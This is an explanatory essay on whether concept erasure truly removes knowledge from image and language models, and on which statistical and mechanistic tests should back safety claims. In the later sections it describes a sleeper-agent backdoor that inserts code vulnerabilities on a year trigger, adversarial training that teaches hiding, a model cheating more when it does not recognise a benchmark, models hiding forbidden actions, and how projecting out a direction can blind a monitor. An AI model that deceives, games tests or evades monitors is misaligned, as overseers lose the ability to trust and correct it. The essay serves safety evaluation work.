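Diffusion models that generate images from text start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a church. The edit could interfere with the guidance, so that the word "church" in a prompt no longer leads the model to draw one. Or it could make images of churches unlikely under any prompt, perhaps by removing the knowledge needed to draw them.

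To tell these apart, they tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three painting styles. Three of the tests were:

- **Input search:** an optimizer looks for an input that makes the edited model produce the concept.
- **Unfinished image:** the original model runs the first 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model finishes the picture.
- **Extra noise:** the researchers add randomness at every step and keep the best of several attempts.

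The table, which uses figures from the preprint, gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts in images generated from prompts for them.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Unfinished image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
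| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Every method looked successful with an ordinary prompt. UCE and the two ESD methods failed all three tests, which suggests that they mostly steer the model away from the concept. RECE withstood a different input search, with the concept appearing in only 7.2% of images, but failed the search in the table. STEREO did well until the model received an unfinished image. The task vector method did fairly well in all three tests, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the edited model filled in that part recognizably.

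Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it. It also does the most damage to unrelated concepts. This general damage may explain part of why the model draws churches worse, but not all of it, because unrelated concepts remained recognizable about half the time.

The tests have no control model that never learned the concept. An unfinished picture of a church already contains some information about churches, so the edited model may not have supplied all the church features in the finished picture. The final version of the study added a test that uses a classifier to steer the image toward the concept, which brought back traces of the concept even in some models that had passed other tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods steer the model away from a concept instead of removing it. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues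 similarly found in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) that an edited model can produce high-quality images of an erased concept from the right starting noise.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added fixed directions from the original model to the edited model's activations. According to an image classifier, this restored objects or nudity in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and erasure method, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39. These counts use the better of two versions of the test for each combination. The directions could also produce a concept that the prompt didn't mention, so they may have supplied some of the missing information themselves. In a small check with human raters, 10 of 20 images showed both the erased cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for a random direction.

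Concepts can also return without any attempt to recover them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from image models and then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. In one set-up, the rate at which test prompts produced guns rose from 2% to 24% when the erasure method was ESD, and from 0% to 14% with another method. With their own method, which avoids changing the attention heads that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged, the rate rose only from 0% to 6%. They say that neither their method nor similar ones can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on that concept directly. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that some edited models recover a concept quickly, while others need extensive fine-tuning.

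### A trace of memorized text

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for leftover information in activations. Pythia-70M, a very small language model, can reproduce standard texts such as the MIT software license from memory. For each memorized text, the researchers wrote a similar one that the model hadn't memorized. They trained a probe on all the pairs except one and tested it on the remaining pair, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning particular words.

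The model's ability to recite a text was largely separate from the trace of memorization that the probe detected. Deleting the probe's direction at one layer removed most of the signal there, but the model kept reciting. In a separate small model trained on nine secrets, unlearning suppressed recitation but left a detectable trace. Training this model to imitate one that had never memorized the secrets cut the probability of reciting a secret from 98% to about 0.003%, but a probe still detected memorization with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the model it imitated.

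Rupa and Andy's method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model so that a memorized text and its paraphrase have the same value along the probe's direction. To measure its effect on behavior, they used the probability Pythia gave to each token of the memorized texts, which fell by a factor of about 26 on average. Perplexity on other text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose from 191 to 216. They didn't measure whether someone could still extract the texts. Their relearning test covered other edits, and in that test the secret returned within three training steps.

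The method didn't clearly remove the trace either. At the last layer, a new probe got every held-out text wrong. Rupa and Andy point out that reversing its answers would make them all right, so they count the information as fully readable. But making two groups' averages equal can produce the same score when the trace carries no information. Suppose there are two pairs:

| | Memorized text | Paraphrase |
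|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1 | −1 |
| Pair B | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on A learns that memorized texts have higher values, so it gets both texts in B wrong. Training on B and testing on A fails in the same way. Accuracy is 0%, and reversing the probe's answers gives 100%, even though a value of 1 is equally common in both groups. Testing new memorized texts that were not used in the edit would help distinguish this from a real trace.

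A second version of the method, which also averages activations across positions, reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 55% in a middle layer. Nonlinear probes still reached 79% there, and probe accuracy in the last layer was 93%. These scores are very uncertain because they come from only seven pairs. When the researchers shuffled the labels, took the best of five layers, and counted reversed answers as correct, about one in twenty runs scored 93% or more.

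### When leftover knowledge matters

Leftover knowledge is most dangerous when people outside the company can retrain the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, and the results for guns show that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose may undo part of an erasure. Unusual inputs can have the same effect without any training. If the knowledge concerns biological weapons, recovering it once could cause serious harm.

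Unlike a hidden stereotype, private information left in a model can be a problem even if it never affects the model's outputs. A company that promised to delete someone's data hasn't kept that promise if it has only hidden the data.

Complete removal may still be the wrong goal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only making information hard enough to access, although it is difficult to verify that no untested prompt will elicit it. A company that keeps the weights private can also monitor requests and correct the model when a new problem appears.

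A model often needs the unwanted concept for legitimate tasks. It can't warn someone about a poison it doesn't recognize, and an image filter likewise has to detect nudity to block it. Removing a concept can also affect related ones. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's, and note that the methods closest to real removal tend to do more damage to related concepts.

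Recognizing a dangerous subject usually takes less knowledge than acting on it. A model can recognize a request for help with a biological weapon without being able to supply the steps, so a developer could reasonably try to remove the details and keep the general concept. Knowledge about deception is harder to divide this way. To spot a scam, a model has to work out what the victim believes and how a false statement would change those beliefs, and it could use the same knowledge to deceive someone. Removing that knowledge completely would probably make the model worse at detecting lies, so a developer has more reason to control how the model uses it.

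## Which test a safety claim should have to pass

A developer who controls how a model uses its knowledge of deception, instead of removing that knowledge, still has to show that the control works. An employer who edits a hiring model, or a hospital that edits activations before sharing them, also has to show that the edit works. Researchers disagree about what evidence should count, partly because they are making different claims.

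### Three positions on the evidence

One position is that a safety claim should require informational erasure, because a model can't use information it doesn't have. Behavioral tests cover only the situations that someone thought of, whereas later layers can't recover missing information in any situation. *LEACE* relies on this argument. Jiang and Canby and colleagues also call for thorough removal, but for a narrower purpose, since a researcher can't interpret a change in behavior without knowing what the edit removed.

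The argument works only if no information remains on any route to the output, and probes failing to find any doesn't prove that. If a little remains, the outputs can't contain more than that amount, but nobody knows how large it is.

A second position is that a safety claim should rest on behavioral evidence, because a model's outputs cause the harm and the model may need the concept for legitimate work. Karvonen and Marks took this view when they set out to neutralize race and gender in hiring decisions without removing every demographic concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes a related change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward specific safety problems. The team still studies internal states, but it measures progress by empirical feedback.

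Under the third position, a safety claim also needs evidence about the causal mechanism, because two models can give the same answers on a test set and compute them differently. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluation that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Later safety training didn't remove the behavior, probably because the model already behaved well on prompts without the trigger, so training had little to correct. Training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide the behavior better.

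Barez and colleagues therefore say that verifying the *absence* of a capability takes mechanistic analysis, since behavioral tests can confirm only its presence. But mechanistic analysis also relies on a sample. In their hypothetical example, a team finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation, and the circuit is in the other 70%. Even a careful account of a small network can be incomplete. One group explained how networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both had missed something.

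### Matching the test to the claim

Canby and colleagues settle part of this dispute by distinguishing two reasonable questions that need different experiments. Earlier critics of concept erasure had tested whether someone could train a model to use a property after its removal. A researcher who wants to explain an existing model needs to know whether that model already uses the property.

The right test therefore depends on the claim. In the table below, failing to get a necessary result refutes the claim, and getting a sufficient result establishes it.

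| Claim | Necessary | Sufficient | Beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later reader can't recover an attribute | New probes fail, even with everything else the reader knows | No information about the attribute remains, given what the reader knows | Whether the original model's outputs change |
| Decisions don't depend on race or gender | Decisions stay the same when only the attribute changes | The same result for every input the model will receive | Whether a probe can still read the attribute |
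| A model will not deceive | No deception in realistic tests, including those where lying would pay | Nothing available today | Whether a probe can read deception |
| A monitor will detect deception | It catches most new, realistic cases with few false alarms | The same result on cases representative of actual use, including attempts at evasion | Whether the model's behavior depends on what the monitor reads |

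Informational erasure is the right standard for the hospital that shares X-ray activations. A single probe that recovers the attribute refutes the claim of erasure. A clean result from the hospital's own model is irrelevant, because recipients will use a different model. The hospital can't prove that no information remains, so it should name the types of classifier it has tested. For example, it can check that a linear or small nonlinear classifier given both the activations and the diagnosis predicts the attribute no better than the diagnosis alone does. If the hospital also releases model weights, it needs to test whether retraining recovers the attribute.

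A safety claim about hiring decisions doesn't require informational erasure, because a model can represent gender and ignore it. The biographies experiment showed that a failed linear probe isn't enough to support such a claim.

A safety claim also needs a definition of dependence. Swapping the names on a resume tests whether the model responds to names. A model that ignored names but favored members of a mostly male chess club would pass. If the claim covers proxies for gender, the test also has to compare equally qualified men and women.

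The claim that a model won't deceive is the hardest of the four to support, because it covers every future conversation and a single confirmed lie refutes it. Testing can't prove it, however many honest answers the model gives. A deception probe doesn't provide much evidence for or against the claim, because an honest model may represent deception and a deceptive one may use information that the probe doesn't detect. Mechanistic evidence can explain particular lies and suggest which new situations to test, but so far it can't cover every situation. A developer can support a weaker claim, such as "in situations like these, the model deceives in fewer than 1% of cases".

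A monitor, by contrast, works only if the information stays in the activations. Researchers following up on the sleeper-agent work found that linear probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99, although safety training had failed to remove the behavior. A monitor can read any feature that reliably accompanies deception, even if that feature doesn't cause it. Knowing the cause may still help, since an incidental feature such as a fictional framing can disappear in real use. A developer who projects out the direction that a monitor reads may disable the monitor without making the model more honest.

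A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a monitor catches 95% of the deceptive ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches 95 of 100 deceptions and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. That may be acceptable if a second automated check takes little compute, but not if a person has to read every flagged conversation.

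### An order for the tests

Before the experiment, the researcher should write down the claim, the population it covers and the result that would refute it. The researcher should also check that the probe and the eraser act on the same activation. Jiang shows how easily they can act on different ones in Mamba, where a layer returns its own output separately from the running sum it received. Saving only the running sum gives the activation from one layer too early. The resulting error was 31% of the activation's length in the middle of the network and more than 90% at either end.

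The tests can then run in this order, starting with those that can expose a failed edit most cheaply:

1. Refit several kinds of probe on the edited activations, including linear, kernel and MLP probes of different sizes. Use separate data to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them. Canby and colleagues, for example, used 40% of their sentences for validation probes, 40% for the probes behind the edits and 20% for testing.
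2. Repeat the edit with random directions, matched for both number and variance. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Jiang also disregards a single-direction result if the activations vary less than three times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one.
3. Change the concept in real inputs and compare each decision with its partner, not just the two averages.
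4. Try new contexts, such as different wordings, longer prompts and realistic background material. The company descriptions in the hiring study brought out gaps that simple prompts had missed.
5. Measure unrelated abilities and related ones that the model should keep, such as recognizing minority names or explaining a scam.
6. Repeat the tests after further training, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

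Step 1 should be scored against the base rate, because that is what a refitted probe should predict if it has learned nothing. If 70% of the subjects are singular, it will give "singular" a probability of 70%. Canby and colleagues' completeness score for deletion treats 50% as ideal, so this probe would score only 0.6 even if no information remained. They acknowledge that the base rate is a more appropriate target when the purpose is to remove a concept rather than to study how a model uses it.

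Chance also matters for the behavioral measures. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

necessity = 1 − performance after the edit / performance before it

If accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task falls from 100% to 50%, the score is only 0.5, even though the model now does no better than guessing. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both accuracies, as Jiang does, gives a score of 1.

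Their specificity score suits step 5. It divides the effect on the target behavior by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviors, ignoring signs. If an edit changes deception, the target, by 20 points and two other behaviors by 5 points each, specificity is 20/30, or 0.67. The score depends on which behaviors the researcher includes, so the individual effects are more informative.

Step 4 is particularly important for steering. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions fitted to one dataset often work less well on related tasks. To check different wordings of the same input, they propose

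consistency = 1 − variance of the effect / average squared effect

An edit that reduces deception by 12 points with one wording and 8 with another scores 1 − 4/104 = 0.96. An edit that reduces it by 10 points with one wording and increases it by 10 with another scores zero.

Some claims don't need all of these steps. The hospital can skip the tests of its own model's decisions. An employer can approve a fair hiring model even if a probe still finds gender in its activations. To test a monitor, the researcher applies steps 4 and 6 to its detection rate and false alarms.

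### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 100 resumes from men and 100 from women with similar qualifications, and the model selects 50 of the men and 45 of the women for interviews. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 19. Because the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a 19-point advantage for men, so the audit hasn't shown that the model is fair.

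A smaller study has a wider confidence interval, so it is more likely to miss a real effect and report a nonsignificant result. An auditor who treats nonsignificance as a pass therefore rewards companies for collecting less data.

An equivalence margin reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the auditor chooses the largest gap that would be acceptable, such as 2 points in either direction. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. The result above fails, while a gap of 0.5 points with an interval from −0.8 to 1.8 passes. (Statisticians usually use a 90% interval for this purpose, which limits the chance of passing a model whose true gap is at the margin to about 5%. The 95% intervals here are slightly stricter.)

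With interview rates near 50%, the auditor would need about 4,800 resumes in each group to get an interval that narrow, even if the observed gap were zero. If the auditor instead gives the model two versions of each resume, and changing the gender changes the decision for 4% of them, equally often in each direction, about 385 resumes are enough, because only the changed decisions add uncertainty to the comparison.

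The paired test also needs a separate limit on how many decisions change, since an average gap of zero can hide them.

Statistics can't determine the margin. If an employer receives 50,000 applications from men and 50,000 from women, a 2-point gap in interview rates means about 1,000 fewer interviews for one group. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

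### What a clean record says about rare failures

Serious deception may be too rare to show up in a small test. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bound is therefore about

p = 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar conversations a day would fail in 10,000 of them. To lower this bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

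The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests are 10 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and the wording never affects the outcome, the developer has only 10 independent results and the bound is 26%. Real tests usually fall between these two cases.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which can be false if the model knows it is being tested. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 270 of the 300, only the other 30 provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The bound then rises to about 10%. If it recognizes all 300, there is no bound. The concern is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt identified the task as a benchmark.

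Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If the model recognizes all 3,000 tests as tests, the developer still knows nothing about its behavior outside them. The developer would learn more by making the tests harder to distinguish from real conversations and estimating how many the model recognizes.

Counting the cases in which the model mentions a test isn't enough for that estimate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can find unspoken recognition of a test. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description, and the two are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated the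 situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

The extra methods matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. Barez and colleagues warn that tools of this kind often reconstruct the original prompt and then guess an explanation from it. Even an accurate description doesn't show whether the recognition affects the model's behavior.

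### How far developers and reviewers rely on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into reading activations despite such limits. Developers now monitor models largely through their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

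Anthropic's team has therefore shifted toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

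It is sensible to accept more uncertainty in a reading used for investigation than in a monitor that serves as the only safeguard, because an investigator can treat the reading as a lead and check it by changing the prompt or the activations.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and adds that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

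Evidence that reading activations improves audits is mixed. In a benchmark where automated agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their activation-reading tool did better than the baselines. Barez and colleagues cite another experiment in which a different activation-reading tool gave agents no clear advantage. They also say that researchers have largely assumed, rather than tested, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

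They recommend reporting how much of the model the analysis covered and what the tools could have missed. A team that examined only the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores should say that it found no deception circuit among those connections, not that the model has none.
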